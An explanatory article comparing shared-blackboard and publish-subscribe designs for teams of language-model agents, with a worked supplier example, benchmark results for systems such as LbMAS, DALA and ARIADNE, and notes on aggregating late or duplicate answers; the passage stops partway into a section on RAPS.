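# Shared blackboard or publish-subscribe hub: how teams of language-model agents coordinate, and what each design does to accuracy, cost and control

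## What are a blackboard and a publish-subscribe hub?

A blackboard and a publish-subscribe hub are two ways to move information between programs working on the same problem. A blackboard is a shared store that every program can read and write, together with a control unit that selects which program acts next. When a program publishes a message to a hub, the hub delivers it to the programs that subscribed to the message's topic. Both designs are decades older than today's language models. Developers now use them to coordinate teams of AI agents, and the choice between them can affect how accurate a team is, what it costs to run and how easily a person can supervise it.

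An agent here is a language model with a role, a set of instructions and often some tools, such as a search engine or a database. Software runs the model in a loop. The model produces text, the software carries out any action the text calls for, and then it adds the result to the model's input for the next turn. *Survey of LLM Agent Communication with MCP* (Sarkar and Sarkar, 2025) lists memory, planning and tool use as the usual modules around the model. The memory module is needed because the model keeps nothing between calls, so anything that should influence its output has to be in the input text. The maximum length of that text is called the context window. Providers measure the window in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word, and charge by the token. When one agent "reads" another's message, software has pasted the message into the first agent's input, where it takes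 up room and costs money.

Limited context windows are one reason to split work among several agents, each with its own documents and part of the job. The team then needs a topology, the pattern of who can read whose messages. For example, every agent can read every other agent's messages, or all messages can go through one central agent.

### The blackboard

The first blackboard system was Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding program developed between 1971 and 1976, according to *The Blackboard Model of Problem Solving and the Evolution of Blackboard Architectures* (Nii, 1986). Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built it to answer spoken questions about a collection of computer science abstracts. It had a vocabulary of 1,011 words, and *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, 1980) reported that it interpreted 90 percent of test sentences correctly.

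Speech is ambiguous at every level. A listener who hears "till Bob rings" may be unable to rule out "tell Bob rings", "till Bob brings" or "tell Bob brings". Hearsay-II kept such rival guesses on the blackboard, each with its position in the recording and a credibility rating. Separate modules, which the designers called knowledge sources, wrote and revised the guesses. SEG cut the sound into labelled segments, POM turned segments into syllable classes, and MOW looked up words that contained those syllables, typically finding about 50 candidates at each position. Other modules strung words into phrases and checked them against the sound. No module called another directly. MOW, for example, ran because a new syllable had appeared on the blackboard. An early account of the design, *A Multi-Level Organization for Problem Solving*, assumed that each module was "errorful and incomplete", so a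 guess had to stay on the blackboard long enough for other modules to support or undercut it.

But one change could trigger far more actions than the computer had time to run. A scheduler therefore gave each waiting action a priority, based on the entries that had triggered it, a short description of what it would probably write, and the state of the best guesses so far. The scheduler ran the action with the highest priority, which changed the board, and then calculated the priorities again. In 1985 Barbara Hayes-Roth's *A Blackboard Architecture for Control* treated the control problem, which is how a system should choose among its possible actions at each point, as a problem in its own right. Her architecture kept knowledge about control separate from knowledge about the subject.

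Nii described a blackboard system as "a collection of intelligent agents who are gathered around a blackboard" (quoted in *Design and Analysis Tools for Concurrent Blackboard Systems*). That description omits the scheduler. Corkill's *Blackboard Systems* (1991) includes it, naming three components: the knowledge sources, the board, and a control component separate from both. Corkill objected to applying the name to any set of programs that happen to communicate through a global database. By that standard, a folder that several agents can edit is not a blackboard system, because nothing decides who should act next. Modern versions, such as the one in Han and Zhang's *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025), keep all three components and use language models in place of the old modules.

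### The publish-subscribe hub

Publish-subscribe grew out of the more practical problem of keeping a large computer network running while its parts change. In *The Information Bus* (1993), Oki, Pfluegl and colleagues described a system for networks of thousands of workstations that had to operate continuously, take on new components and work with existing software. One of its four design principles was anonymous communication. Oki and colleagues reported that chip factories and trading floors used the system.

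In a publish-subscribe hub, a program registers its interest in a topic, and the hub stores the subscription. When another program publishes a message on that topic, the hub notifies every subscriber. Some hubs also filter by content, so that a trader's program can receive one company's share price only when it falls below 100. In the simplest case, every program subscribes to the same topic and each message is broadcast to the whole group, as when a hub sends one task to a whole team of agents.

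What does a hub add to ordinary messages between programs? Eugster, Felber and colleagues, in *The Many Faces of Publish/Subscribe* (2003), answer with three kinds of decoupling:

- Space: publishers and subscribers need no reference to each other, and neither side needs to know how many there are on the other. A developer can add a fourth agent to a team of three without touching the first three.
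- Time: the two sides need not be active at the same moment. A subscriber can receive a message after its publisher has disconnected.
- Synchronisation: a publisher does not stop and wait while the hub delivers its message, and a subscriber can receive a notification in the middle of other work.

Ordinary message passing lacks the first two and frees only the sender from waiting. A team of agents loses some of this freedom when it needs a single answer, because whatever combines the replies must either wait for them all or proceed without the late ones.

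### State and events

A blackboard system can alert agents to changes, as a hub does, instead of leaving them to check the board. In Hearsay-II, modules declared in advance which kinds of change concerned them, in effect subscribing to those changes. When such a change occurred, a monitor queued the right module, so the modules did not have to scan the board repeatedly.

A blackboard holds the current state of the work for agents to return to, while a hub passes on events that are lost after delivery unless someone stores them. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) makes the same distinction between work that accumulates and work that flows as discrete events.

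Corkill explains that the state is worth keeping because a module may write something that looks irrelevant to every other module until much later, when progress on another part of the problem makes its value clear. If the entry is still on the board, no module has to work it out again. A control component can also look for promising entries that no module has used and direct effort at finding out why they did not fit. With a bare hub, the same message reaches its subscribers too early to be of use, and an agent that joins afterwards never receives it.

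Real systems often combine features of both designs. Time decoupling, as Eugster and colleagues describe it, requires some storage, because a disconnected subscriber can receive a message later only if some component has kept it. Hubs built around a central database keep messages until subscribers can process them. Distributed hubs generally do not, so a subscriber that crashes may never receive the messages it missed. Several shared-memory systems have also added notifications so that readers don't have to keep checking for new data. A stored stream of events still differs from a board, where an agent can revise an existing entry. If an agent reports that a delivery was late and a correction follows, the stream contains both messages, and each reader has to work out which one is right.

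### Four choices that every team design makes

"Blackboard" and "hub" each stand for a package of decisions, and a designer can take most of those decisions separately.

On a plain blackboard, every agent sees every entry, though Han and Zhang also give agents private areas for settling disputes. In a hub, each agent's subscriptions determine what it sees. A hub can share information just as widely as a blackboard if every agent subscribes to every other agent's output.

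An agent can see a message without being activated by it. In Hearsay-II, many modules might have had something to add, and the scheduler chose one to run. The simplest hub activates every subscriber. But narrow topics would make a hub more selective, and a blackboard's control unit could activate the whole team in every round.

Agents can also act in turn or in parallel. *Beyond Self-Talk* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a survey of communication in agent teams, distinguishes teams that speak one by one, teams that speak simultaneously, and teams that speak simultaneously with a summariser to condense the messages. Its table classifies almost seventy systems. Only six are labelled as blackboard systems, but they cover all three timings, so a blackboard can work with any of them. The timing does affect how useful the board is. If all agents act once, at the same moment and from the same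 starting text, none of them sees another's entry before writing its own, and the board gives them nothing that a broadcast would not.

The last decision is how the team arrives at its final answer. An evaluator selects one proposal and leaves the rest. An aggregator makes one answer out of several, by counting votes or by writing a synthesis. People tend to associate the evaluator with the board and the aggregator with the hub, but all four combinations are possible:

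| | Evaluator selects one proposal | Aggregator makes one answer from several |
|---|---|---|
| Blackboard | Agents post rival proposals and comment on them; the evaluator picks one | Agents post partial findings; the aggregator reads the board and writes a single answer |
| Hub | Responders answer the broadcast task separately; the evaluator picks one answer | Responders answer the broadcast task separately; the aggregator takes a vote or writes a synthesis |

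Hearsay-II fits more than one cell of the table, because STOP, the module that ended its work, output either the best phrase on the board or a set of complementary phrases. "Blackboard with evaluator" and "hub with aggregator" are therefore two common combinations, in opposite corners of the table. An experiment that compares them changes two things at once, so if one team scores higher, the result alone cannot show whether the shared board or the way of choosing the answer made the difference.

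### An example: two suppliers and one clause

In an invented example, a company must choose between supplier A and supplier B, and it has three agents. One has the contracts, one has the delivery records, and one has a file of press reports. None of them can open the others' documents.

The delivery records show 100 past orders from each supplier. A was late 18 times and B 9 times, measured against the date on the order. The press file contains a complaint from another of A's customers about delays. The contracts look much alike, and A is slightly cheaper. But A's contract has a clause that extends the delivery date by one day for each day the buyer takes to approve a sample, and the company was often slow to approve. Once someone applies the clause to the approval dates in the delivery records, 14 of A's 18 late deliveries turn out to have been on time, which leaves A with 4 late deliveries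 and B with 9.

Suppose a hub broadcasts the question and the three agents answer as responders, so none sees the others' answers. The contracts agent recommends A on price. The other two recommend B, which wins a vote by two to one. An evaluator that picks the answer with the firmest figures will probably also choose B. An aggregator that writes a synthesis has a better chance of getting the right answer, but only if the right details reach it. The contracts agent may leave the clause out, because nothing in its own documents suggests that lateness is in dispute. And if the records agent reports only "18 against 9", the aggregator cannot redo the count even if it has the clause, because it lacks each delivery's date.

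On a blackboard, the contracts agent can post the clause, and the records agent can then count again using the dates it holds. If the records agent acts first, it posts its "18 against 9", which gives the contracts agent a reason to look for clauses about dates. The count is then corrected only if the control unit calls the records agent a second time. If the team stops after one turn each, the board contains both the clause and the wrong count, and whoever writes the final answer has to notice that they conflict.

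A hub can also allow the correction. If the records agent subscribes to the topic where the contracts agent publishes its findings, it receives the clause as an event and can do the recount. The broadcast version prevents this because its responders must answer without seeing one another's answers, a restriction on visibility that a hub doesn't require.

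## How does a blackboard team reach an answer?

A blackboard team adds to a shared text in rounds. It stops when one agent finds enough in the text to answer the question, or when the rounds run out. Han and Zhang call their version LbMAS. For each question, a language model first invents one to three experts, each with a role name and a short description. Five standing agents, the same for every question, join them. The software assigns each agent one of two language models at random, and then the cycle begins:

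1. The control unit, also a language model, receives the question, the list of agents and everything on the board. It returns the names of the agents that should act in this round.
2. The first agent on that list receives the whole board as input and writes a message, which the software adds to the board.
3. The next agent does the same, and its input already includes the first agent's message.
4. When all the chosen agents have acted, the control unit reads the longer board and chooses again.

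The cycle ends when the decider, one of the standing agents, gives an answer, or after four rounds. Because the board grows after every message, agents in the same round work in sequence. The order of the control unit's list can therefore affect what each agent reads.

LbMAS agents have no memory modules. An agent that acts in the first round and again in the third has access to its earlier work only through the board. This keeps inputs shorter, because no agent's input includes its own history as well as the shared one. But when the software deletes a message from the board, the agent that wrote it also loses access to it.

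### The standing agents and the closing vote

Each standing agent has one job:

- The planner writes a plan and splits a hard question into smaller tasks. Its prompt forbids it to solve them.
- The critic lists messages that look wrong or misleading and explains why, so that the agents responsible can think again.
- The conflict-resolver looks for messages that contradict each other and names the agents that wrote them.
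- The cleaner lists useless or redundant messages, which the software then deletes.
- The decider checks whether the board contains enough for a final answer. If so, it writes the answer. If not, it replies that it is waiting for more information.

The other four agents also have a stock reply for when they have nothing to add. The reply is short, but the agent has to read the whole board before giving it.

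When the conflict-resolver names two agents, they can argue in a private space that the rest of the team can't read. Each then writes a new message on the public board. The other agents use fewer tokens because they don't read the argument, but they can't check how the two came to agree.

LbMAS can also finish with a vote. When the cycle stops, every agent reads the board and gives an answer. If there are $N$ answers, the software scores each one by adding up its similarity to all the others:

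$$V(a_i) = \sum_{j=1,\, j \neq i}^{N} \mathrm{sim}(a_i, a_j)$$

The answer with the highest score wins. On a multiple-choice question, two identical answers can be given a similarity of 1 and two different answers a similarity of 0. If five agents answer C, C, C, A and B, each C then scores 2 and the other two answers score 0, so the formula gives the same result as an ordinary vote. The formula is more useful for written answers, where two agents may express the same thing in different words. The result then depends heavily on how similarity is measured. A measure that compares characters would rate "x = 12" and "x = 13" as nearly the same answer.

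In the previous section's terms, the vote is an aggregator. The decider can act as an evaluator or an aggregator, because its prompt requires a final answer but doesn't specify whether to adopt one agent's proposal or combine several.

### The supplier question in two rounds

In the supplier example, the contracts, records and press agents take the place of the invented experts. The board starts with only the question of whether to buy from A or B.

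Suppose the control unit picks the planner, the records agent, the press agent and the contracts agent, in that order, for the first round. The planner proposes comparing price and reliability. The records agent posts its count of late deliveries, 18 for A against 9 for B, and recommends B. The press agent adds the other customer's complaint about A's delays. Two messages on the board now concern lateness, so the contracts agent has a reason to look for terms about dates. It posts the clause about sample approvals, notes that A is slightly cheaper, and recommends A.

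The second round starts with contradictory recommendations on the board. The control unit picks the conflict-resolver, the cleaner and the decider. The conflict-resolver names the contracts agent and the records agent, which move to a private space. There the records agent applies the clause to the approval dates in its files. It then posts the new count of 4 late deliveries for A and 9 for B on the public board. The contracts agent reposts its recommendation. The cleaner lists the old count as useless, and the software deletes it. The decider chooses A, which is cheaper and was late less often.

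A closing vote among the three agents with documents would probably give the same result. Even if the press agent still answered B because of the complaint, the two votes for A would each score 1 and the vote for B would score 0.

Here the conflict-resolver brought the records agent back to recount. The order in the first round also mattered, because if the contracts agent had acted first, it might have posted only the price. The team would then have needed the second round to find the clause and perhaps a third to recount.

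### How well LbMAS did

Han and Zhang tested LbMAS on questions that every agent could read in full, unlike the supplier example, where agents had private documents. They used six benchmarks (standard sets of test questions): MMLU (general knowledge), ARC-Challenge (science), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), a set of date puzzles, and two mathematics sets, MATH and GSM8K. LbMAS and the rival teams used the same random mix of two models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for LbMAS, the best rival team and three simpler methods.

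| Method | Average | MMLU | ARC | GPQA | Dates | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LbMAS, answer from the decider | 81.68 | 85.35 | 93.43 | 54.04 | 90.00 | 72.80 | 94.46 |
| ChatEval, a team that debates | 80.56 | 84.21 | 93.25 | 51.26 | 90.00 | 70.20 | 94.46 |
| One Qwen model, reasoning step by step | 80.09 | 84.82 | 92.74 | 44.94 | 87.20 | 76.40 | 94.46 |
| One Qwen model, answering directly | 59.94 | 76.40 | 89.50 | 36.36 | 74.40 | 40.20 | 42.83 |
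| Majority vote | 60.64 | 81.49 | 91.97 | 41.41 | 73.20 | 36.00 | 39.80 |

LbMAS has the best average, but only by 1.12 points over ChatEval and 1.59 over the single Qwen model. Almost all of its lead over the single model comes from GPQA-Diamond. On the other five benchmarks, LbMAS averages 87.2 and the single model 87.1. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, so a score near 54 percent has a standard error of about 3.5 points. LbMAS's 9-point lead over the single model on that benchmark is therefore fairly convincing, but its lead of less than 3 points over ChatEval could easily be luck. The budgets were also unequal, because the single model produced one answer while the team had several agents and up to four rounds.

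The choice of model mattered a lot. On MATH, the blackboard helped the stronger model, Qwen, a little and hurt the weaker one, Llama. An all-Qwen team scored 78.6, against 76.4 for one Qwen model reasoning step by step, while an all-Llama team scored 58.4, against 62.2 for one Llama model. On GPQA, however, the all-Llama team scored 50.50, far above the single Llama model's 35.35, and the mixed team outscored both one-model teams.

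The majority-vote baseline appears to count answers that the models gave without reasoning. It averages 60.64, almost 20 points below a single Qwen model that reasons step by step. On GSM8K it scores 39.80, which is between the two models' scores when they answer directly (34.57 for Llama and 42.83 for Qwen), while either model gets more than 94 percent right when it reasons first. In a real hub that takes a vote, responders would normally reason before answering, so the 21-point gap between LbMAS and this baseline is no evidence that a board beats a hub.

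The advantage disappears against a stronger vote. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with a majority vote of independent agents that used the same number of output tokens. Its re-implementation of DeLM, another system whose agents share a blackboard, never beat the vote on six benchmarks where every agent could see the whole question. The paper's own blackboard team of four Qwen3.8-27B agents scored 90.9 percent on GPQA-Diamond, which was not a confirmed improvement even over a single agent. Neither system was LbMAS, so a team with a good control unit might have done better. But most of LbMAS's lead over a single model came from GPQA, which leaves much less room for improvement with models this strong.

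LbMAS scored nearly the same on average whether the decider chose the answer (81.68) or the agents voted at the end (81.65). Han and Zhang attribute this to the agents agreeing by the end of the discussion. That fits MMLU, where all the agents agreed on 89.8 percent of the questions. It explains less on MATH, where they all agreed on only 29.4 percent, yet the two methods scored 72.8 and 72.6. Perhaps the voters often followed the decider, whose answer was already on the board when they voted.

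On MATH, LbMAS used 4.7 million tokens for 500 questions, compared with 5.5 million for ChatEval. MultiPersona used the fewest of any team, 2.2 million, but got only 65.8 percent of the questions right. AFlow, which first searches for a good workflow on training examples, used 16.7 million, including 14.6 million for the search. If a company reused the workflow on several thousand similar questions, AFlow would use fewer tokens in total than LbMAS.

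### What the control unit is for

Han and Zhang also ran LbMAS without its control unit. Each agent then decided for itself whether to respond to the board. Accuracy hardly moved, while token use rose by a factor of between 2.9 and 4.5:

| | Accuracy with control unit | Accuracy without | Tokens with | Tokens without | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 85.17 | 85.52 | 5.1 million | 18.8 million | 3.7 times |
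| GPQA | 54.04 | 53.53 | 3.0 million | 13.3 million | 4.5 times |
| MATH | 72.60 | 72.80 | 4.7 million | 13.9 million | 2.9 times |

In this system, the control unit mainly saved money by reducing token use. On GPQA and MATH, accuracy with and without it differed by one question on each benchmark, so the agents were about as good as the control unit at judging when they had something to add. But an agent has to read the board to make that judgement, which uses many tokens with up to eight agents and several rounds. An average MMLU question took about 4,500 tokens with the control unit and 16,500 without it.

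Using a language model to choose the next agent may take more tokens than using simple rules. In *DeALOG*, Chakraborty, Shekhar and colleagues (2026) built a team around a shared log, with a simple program that offers each agent a turn in a fixed order. A rule first checks the log, for example for a table or a mention of an image, and skips the agent if its specialty is not needed. When the researchers added a language model to read the log and pick the next agent, as the control unit in LbMAS does, token use rose by 41 percent. Accuracy on questions about text, tables and images fell from 78 to 76 percent, and the gap grew to nine points when the researchers corrupted 30 percent of the evidence.

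These results are compatible, because the two teams without a language-model controller worked differently. When LbMAS lost its control unit, every agent had to read the board and decide. DeALOG already used a rule to make that decision without calling a language model, so adding a controller was an extra expense. A rule like this works when each agent has a fixed specialty, such as reading tables, but it would be harder to write for LbMAS, which creates new experts for every question.

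Han and Zhang tested the cleaner by having it mark redundant messages instead of deleting them. Scores fell on all three benchmarks, from 85.17 to 84.38 on MMLU, from 54.04 to 53.53 on GPQA and from 72.60 to 71.00 on MATH. These drops are small, equal to about nine, one and eight questions respectively. Chakraborty and colleagues use a milder form of cleaning, in which software discards entries that nearly repeat others. When they switched this off, token use rose by 13.3 percent and accuracy barely changed.

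Deleting whole messages is riskier than discarding repeats because, as Corkill pointed out, an entry's value may become clear only later. If the contracts agent had posted its clause about sample approvals before anyone mentioned lateness, a cleaner called at that moment might have had it deleted because it seemed unrelated to anything else on the board. The risk is lower with the benchmark questions, because an agent can always reread the question, which contains everything the team was given.

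More rounds did not reliably help. Han and Zhang tested limits of two, four, six and eight rounds. GPQA scores were 52.02, 54.04, 53.03 and 51.01, and MMLU also peaked at four. The MATH score was highest at eight, at 74.80, but was lower at six than at two. The limit mattered little because the decider usually ended the discussion early. Even with a limit of eight, questions took between 3.1 and 3.5 rounds on average. Han and Zhang chose a limit of four after seeing these results, which came from the same questions as the main comparison. This slightly favors LbMAS, since its GPQA score with a limit of eight would have been just below ChatEval's.

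### Agents that volunteer or bid

Without its control unit, LbMAS is a team of volunteers. The data-discovery system in Salemi, Parmar and colleagues' *LLM-based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science* (2025) also relies on volunteers. A main agent posts requests, and each helper decides whether to answer, with answers going on a separate response board. Volunteering is useful when no central component has information about what each agent can do. But each volunteer judges only its own contribution, so two agents may offer the same fact.

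Bidding lets a team compare the offers. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Communication*, built DALA, a system in which agents compete to send messages to the rest of the team. It broadcasts the messages and has no board in the sense used here, but its auction does the same job as a control unit. Each agent drafts a message, and a small neural network predicts how much the message would help the team. The software compares that prediction, $v_i$, with the average for the round, $\bar{v}$, and divides by the spread of the predictions, $\sigma$, and by the message's length in tokens, $L$:

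$$b_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{v_i - \bar{v}}{\sigma} \cdot \frac{1}{L}\right)$$

(The full formula adds a tiny constant to $\sigma$ to avoid division by zero.) A short, useful message gets a high bid. Depending on the bid, the agent sends its full message, a summary, a few keywords or nothing. The auction then picks the set of messages with the highest total bid that fits within the round's token budget.

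Suppose there is room for 100 tokens, and three agents have drafted messages of 60, 50 and 40 tokens with bids of 5, 4 and 3. The first two messages don't fit together, so the auction picks the first and third, whose bids total 8. During training, each winning agent also receives a penalty equal to the value of the bids its message displaced. Without the first message, the auction would have picked the second and third, for a total of 7. The third message accounts for 3 of that and is picked either way, so the first agent's penalty is 4. The third agent's penalty is zero because its message displaced no other.

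With GPT-4, DALA scored 96.18 percent on GSM8K using 6.2 million tokens. A debating team scored 90.2 percent with 22 million, and a single model answering directly scored 85.4 percent with 3.5 million. DALA's gains depend on its trained network. When Fan and colleagues replaced the network's predictions with a rule of thumb, such as bidding by message length, DALA's score on MMLU fell from 84.32 to 75.77, below the 82.14 of a single model. Without the penalty in training, average token use almost doubled and accuracy fell. A control unit like the one in LbMAS needs no such training.

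It is also unclear exactly how DALA decides when an agent should stay silent. The formula gives any message of below-average value a bid of zero, which means the agent stays silent. In a small team, this should silence a good share of the agents in every round. Yet Fan and colleagues report that agents chose silence only 3 to 6 percent of the time when the budget was generous, and 33 to 40 percent when it was tight. Those figures are hard to reconcile with the published formula.

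### An evaluator that scores rival proposals

In LbMAS, a critic can object to a proposal, but no agent keeps a running score of each proposal's quality. *ARIADNE* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) added such scoring for programming contests, where a program must give the right output within time and memory limits.

ARIADNE's board has four parts. The first contains the constraints and special cases taken from the problem statement. The others hold competing ideas for an algorithm, tests and inputs that made earlier programs fail, and possible repairs. Agents cannot change the first part once the search has begun. This stops them from drifting away from the original problem, but any mistake in reading the problem statement also stays uncorrected.

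The system explores a tree in which each node holds one draft program and the state of the board. In each step of the search:

1. The software selects a draft that looks promising or that it has rarely tried.
2. The scoring agent runs the draft on tests and gives it a reward, $R = 0.6\,R_{\text{corr}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{perf}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{struct}}$, where the three terms measure correctness, efficiency and code quality.
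3. The scoring agent writes failed inputs and hints for repairs on the board.
4. Other agents use the board to propose a different algorithm, a new program, more tests or a repair, and each proposal becomes a new branch.
5. The software updates the average reward of every node on the path that led to the draft.

This method is called Monte Carlo tree search. To choose between the branches $u$ that leave a node $v$, the software computes

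$$UCB(u) = \bar{X}(u) + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln(N(v)+1)}{N(u)}}$$

Here $\bar{X}(u)$ is the branch's average reward so far and $N$ counts visits. The second term is a bonus for branches that the search has visited less often, and the constant $C$ sets its size. Suppose the search has passed through a node ten times. It tried one program eight times, with an average reward of 0.6, and a second program twice, with an average of 0.4. With $C = 1$, the first scores about 1.15 and the second about 1.49. The choice is partly random, but the higher score makes the second program more likely to get the next try, with a probability of about 64 percent at ARIADNE's default setting.

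The search ends when a draft passes the full set of tests. If the budget runs out first, the draft with the highest reward becomes the team's answer.

Wei and colleagues compared ARIADNE with three other multi-agent programming systems, using four language models and four benchmarks. ARIADNE came first in all 16 combinations. On average, its first submission solved 29.7 percent of the problems, compared with 17.7 percent for the next-best system, CodeSim. In two real contests with 26 problems in total, ARIADNE solved 7 and CodeSim solved 3 with one submission per problem. With up to five submissions per problem, ARIADNE solved 14 and CodeSim solved 10.

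ARIADNE also used many more tokens. With GPT-4o on the APPS benchmark, it solved 62 of 150 problems using 3.0 million tokens, while CodeSim solved 27 using 1.2 million. Tokens per solved problem were similar, at about 49,000 for ARIADNE and 44,000 for CodeSim, but the comparison doesn't show how many problems CodeSim would have solved with 3.0 million tokens. ARIADNE used much of its total to check and fix programs. Its repair agent alone read about four times as many tokens per APPS problem as the agent that wrote new programs.

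Wei and colleagues kept ARIADNE's board and agents but replaced its tree search with a simpler rule that always takes the step that looks best at the moment. The success rate on APPS fell from 41.3 to 34.7 percent, still nearly twice CodeSim's 18.0 percent. So most of the gap to CodeSim came from features that both versions of ARIADNE share, including the board, the tests and the repairs. The board's own share is unknown because none of the comparisons removes only the board.

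ARIADNE's evaluator can run a program to check whether it works, which few other tasks allow. The choice between two suppliers has no such test, so an evaluator would have to judge the recommendations from what the agents had written.

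## How does a hub with an aggregator reach an answer?

A hub team sends one task to several agents, collects their separate answers and makes a single answer out of them. Software engineers call this arrangement scatter-gather. AWS's *Scatter-gather pattern*, a guide from Amazon's cloud division, explains it with an airline website that searches for seats. With agents in place of the search services, a run goes like this:

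1. A controller gives the task a unique ID and publishes it to a topic.
2. The broker, the part of the hub that passes messages on, delivers a copy to every agent subscribed to the topic.
3. Each responder works on its copy, in parallel with the others and without receiving their answers.
4. When a responder finishes, it sends its answer to a response queue, marked with the task's ID.
5. The aggregator takes answers from the queue and stores them, grouped by ID, until a rule tells it that a group is complete.
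6. The aggregator turns the group into one answer and returns it.

The ID matters once the team has two tasks in progress, because an answer such as "the cheaper one" means nothing without its question.

Publish-subscribe only routes messages, so developers have to build the gathering, waiting and deciding on top of it. Enterprise Integration Patterns, a catalogue of designs for connecting programs, lists three things they must specify: which messages belong together, when a group is complete, and how to combine its contents. Spring, a Java toolkit, can help by labelling messages with a group ID, a position number and a total count. According to the *Aggregator* page of its manual, it adds these labels automatically when a program splits a task into parts, but developers have to switch them on when a program publishes to a channel.

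### Late, missing and duplicate answers

Because a publisher doesn't need to know who subscribes, the aggregator may have no count of the answers to expect. The developer can supply a count, or choose a rule that works without one. The usual rules are:

- Wait for all the answers. The aggregator then has the most to work with, but one missing answer holds up the whole group.
- Wait for a fixed time and use whatever has arrived.
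- Take the first answer and ignore the rest.
- Wait for a fixed time, but stop early if an answer scores above a preset minimum.
- Wait for a quorum, meaning a set number of answers out of the total.

*Toward Reliable Design of LLM-Enabled Agentic Workflows* (2026) multiplies the agents' reliabilities when a workflow needs every output, which shows why waiting for every agent is fragile. If each of five agents independently answers in time on 95 percent of tasks, all five do so on only $0.95^5$, or about 77 percent, of tasks. At least four answer in time on about 98 percent.

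*Optimizing Sequential Multi-Step Tasks with Parallel LLM Agents* (2025) applied a quorum to whole teams. A manager writes $n$ different plans for a task and gives each plan to a separate team. The manager then either stops at the first answer or waits for $k$ of the $n$ answers and merges them.

How many answers the aggregator needs depends on how it combines them. A majority vote among five responders is decided once three have given the same answer. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) also argues against waiting for slow agents once enough agree, although it warns that agents often change their answers after reading one another's reasoning. Responders that work separately don't see that reasoning, so an early majority won't change. An aggregator that synthesizes the answers has more reason to wait, because a missing answer may contain a fact that none of the others has.

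When an answer arrives after its group has closed, Spring can send it to a discard channel. The aggregator has to keep a record of each closed group to identify late answers, and these records can eventually fill the computer's memory. If the software deletes a record too soon, a late answer starts a new group under the old ID. If that group has a time limit, the team could then produce a second "final" answer based on one responder.

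An agent that will never reply looks the same as a slow one. The aggregator can repeat the request if it can identify which agent to ask. Otherwise it has to use the replies it received, and AWS advises telling the client that the response is incomplete. That warning matters more when each agent has different documents, because no other agent can supply the missing information.

Blackboard teams need time limits too. *ArcticSwarm* (2026), a research team with a shared board, begins to wind down at 90 percent of its time budget and has a soft deadline at 100 percent. If it is still running 200 seconds later, ordinary software assembles an answer from the board without calling a language model, so this fallback works even when a slow model call caused the delay. A hard stop follows after another 100 seconds.

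Duplicates can come from the hub itself. By default, Google Cloud's messaging service guarantees that it will deliver each message at least once, so it may deliver some more than once. For example, it may resend a message that a subscriber doesn't acknowledge before the deadline. An agent that works for several minutes and acknowledges the task only at the end could easily receive it again. It would then do the work twice, at twice the cost, and might give two different answers. The service also has an exactly-once option, but according to Google Cloud's *Exactly-once delivery*, the guarantee covers only subscribers that connect in the same region.

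A simple safeguard against duplicate messages is to accept only one answer per responder for each task ID. An aggregator that only counts messages could treat two copies of one responder's answer and one copy of another's as a full set of three. Removing answers with identical text would discard valid votes, because three responders who independently answer B would be counted as one.

### What the aggregator does with the answers

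Once a group is complete, the aggregator can do one of four things:

- Concatenate: put the answers in a list unchanged. Spring's aggregator does this by default, as does a router described in Enterprise Integration Patterns' *Scatter-Gather*. Every detail survives, but a person or another program still has to reach a conclusion.
- Vote: count matching answers. This suits a choice between A and B, but the responders' reasons play no part in the result.
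- Rank: score the answers and keep the best. Apache Camel's *Scatter-Gather* gives the example of a program that collects quotes from beer vendors and keeps the lowest. If a vendor is late, the program uses the best price so far.
- Synthesise: have a language model read the answers and write a new one.

Software manuals use "aggregator" for all four, but a component that ranks answers and keeps one is an evaluator in the terms of the earlier sections.

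*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) compared ranking with voting in which a leader proposes one answer and the other agents accept or reject it. Ranking was right 71 percent of the time, against 64 percent for voting that required two-thirds of the agents to accept and 50 percent for voting that required a majority. However, the experiment assumed that the leader proposed roughly the worst answer that could still pass, which was about a third of the way down the ranking under the two-thirds rule and about halfway down under the majority rule. The gap therefore shows how much accuracy a team loses by accepting a barely passable proposal, and a good leader would narrow it.

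An aggregator can use more or less of the responders' work when it merges their answers. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) distinguishes three methods. In the first, one model call reads all the solutions. In the second, parallel calls each write a summary, and a final call merges the summaries. In the third and most elaborate, a separate agent works through several steps to produce the answer. An aggregator that reads only the solutions can't use a detail that a responder found but left out. A later section covers whether merging answers beats selecting one.

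### Who receives the answers

*BMW Agents* (Crawford, Duffy and colleagues, 2024) describes an early framework for automating company tasks. In its Broadcast mode, a lead agent sends the same message to every other agent in its unit, and each answers without information about the others. The lead waits for every response, then either broadcasts another message or gives the final result. Only the lead sees all the answers, so it is both controller and aggregator.

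The lead can wait for all of its responders because it has a list of them, unlike the controller in the airline example. Each responder keeps its own exchange with the lead in memory until the task ends, so a second broadcast can build on the first. The responders still can't read one another's replies. Microsoft's Agent Framework has a similar pattern called concurrent orchestration, in which agents work independently on the same task and the software collects and aggregates their results.

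The message hub in AgentScope, a framework from Alibaba, instead passes every new message to all its members (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025, *AgentScope 1.0*). In the paper's example, agents called Alice, Bob and Charlie introduce themselves in turn, and Charlie's input includes the other two introductions. A developer can also remove a member partway through and announce the departure to the rest.

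This hub behaves like a shared transcript, and its members see about as much as agents on a plain blackboard. But the developer's code sets the speaking order, whereas on a blackboard a control unit would do so. Members also store incoming messages in their own memories, so an agent can't correct a single shared entry for everyone. If a developer added a vote at the end, it would count answers that had influenced one another. Agents therefore don't necessarily work independently just because a framework's manual calls their setup a "hub".

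### RAPS: matching messages to interests

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents*, built RAPS, a publish-subscribe system that sends each message only to agents likely to have a use for it. An agent's subscription is a description of its role, such as "Python Expert". Each agent has its own broker, so no central component directs the messages. A run goes as follows:

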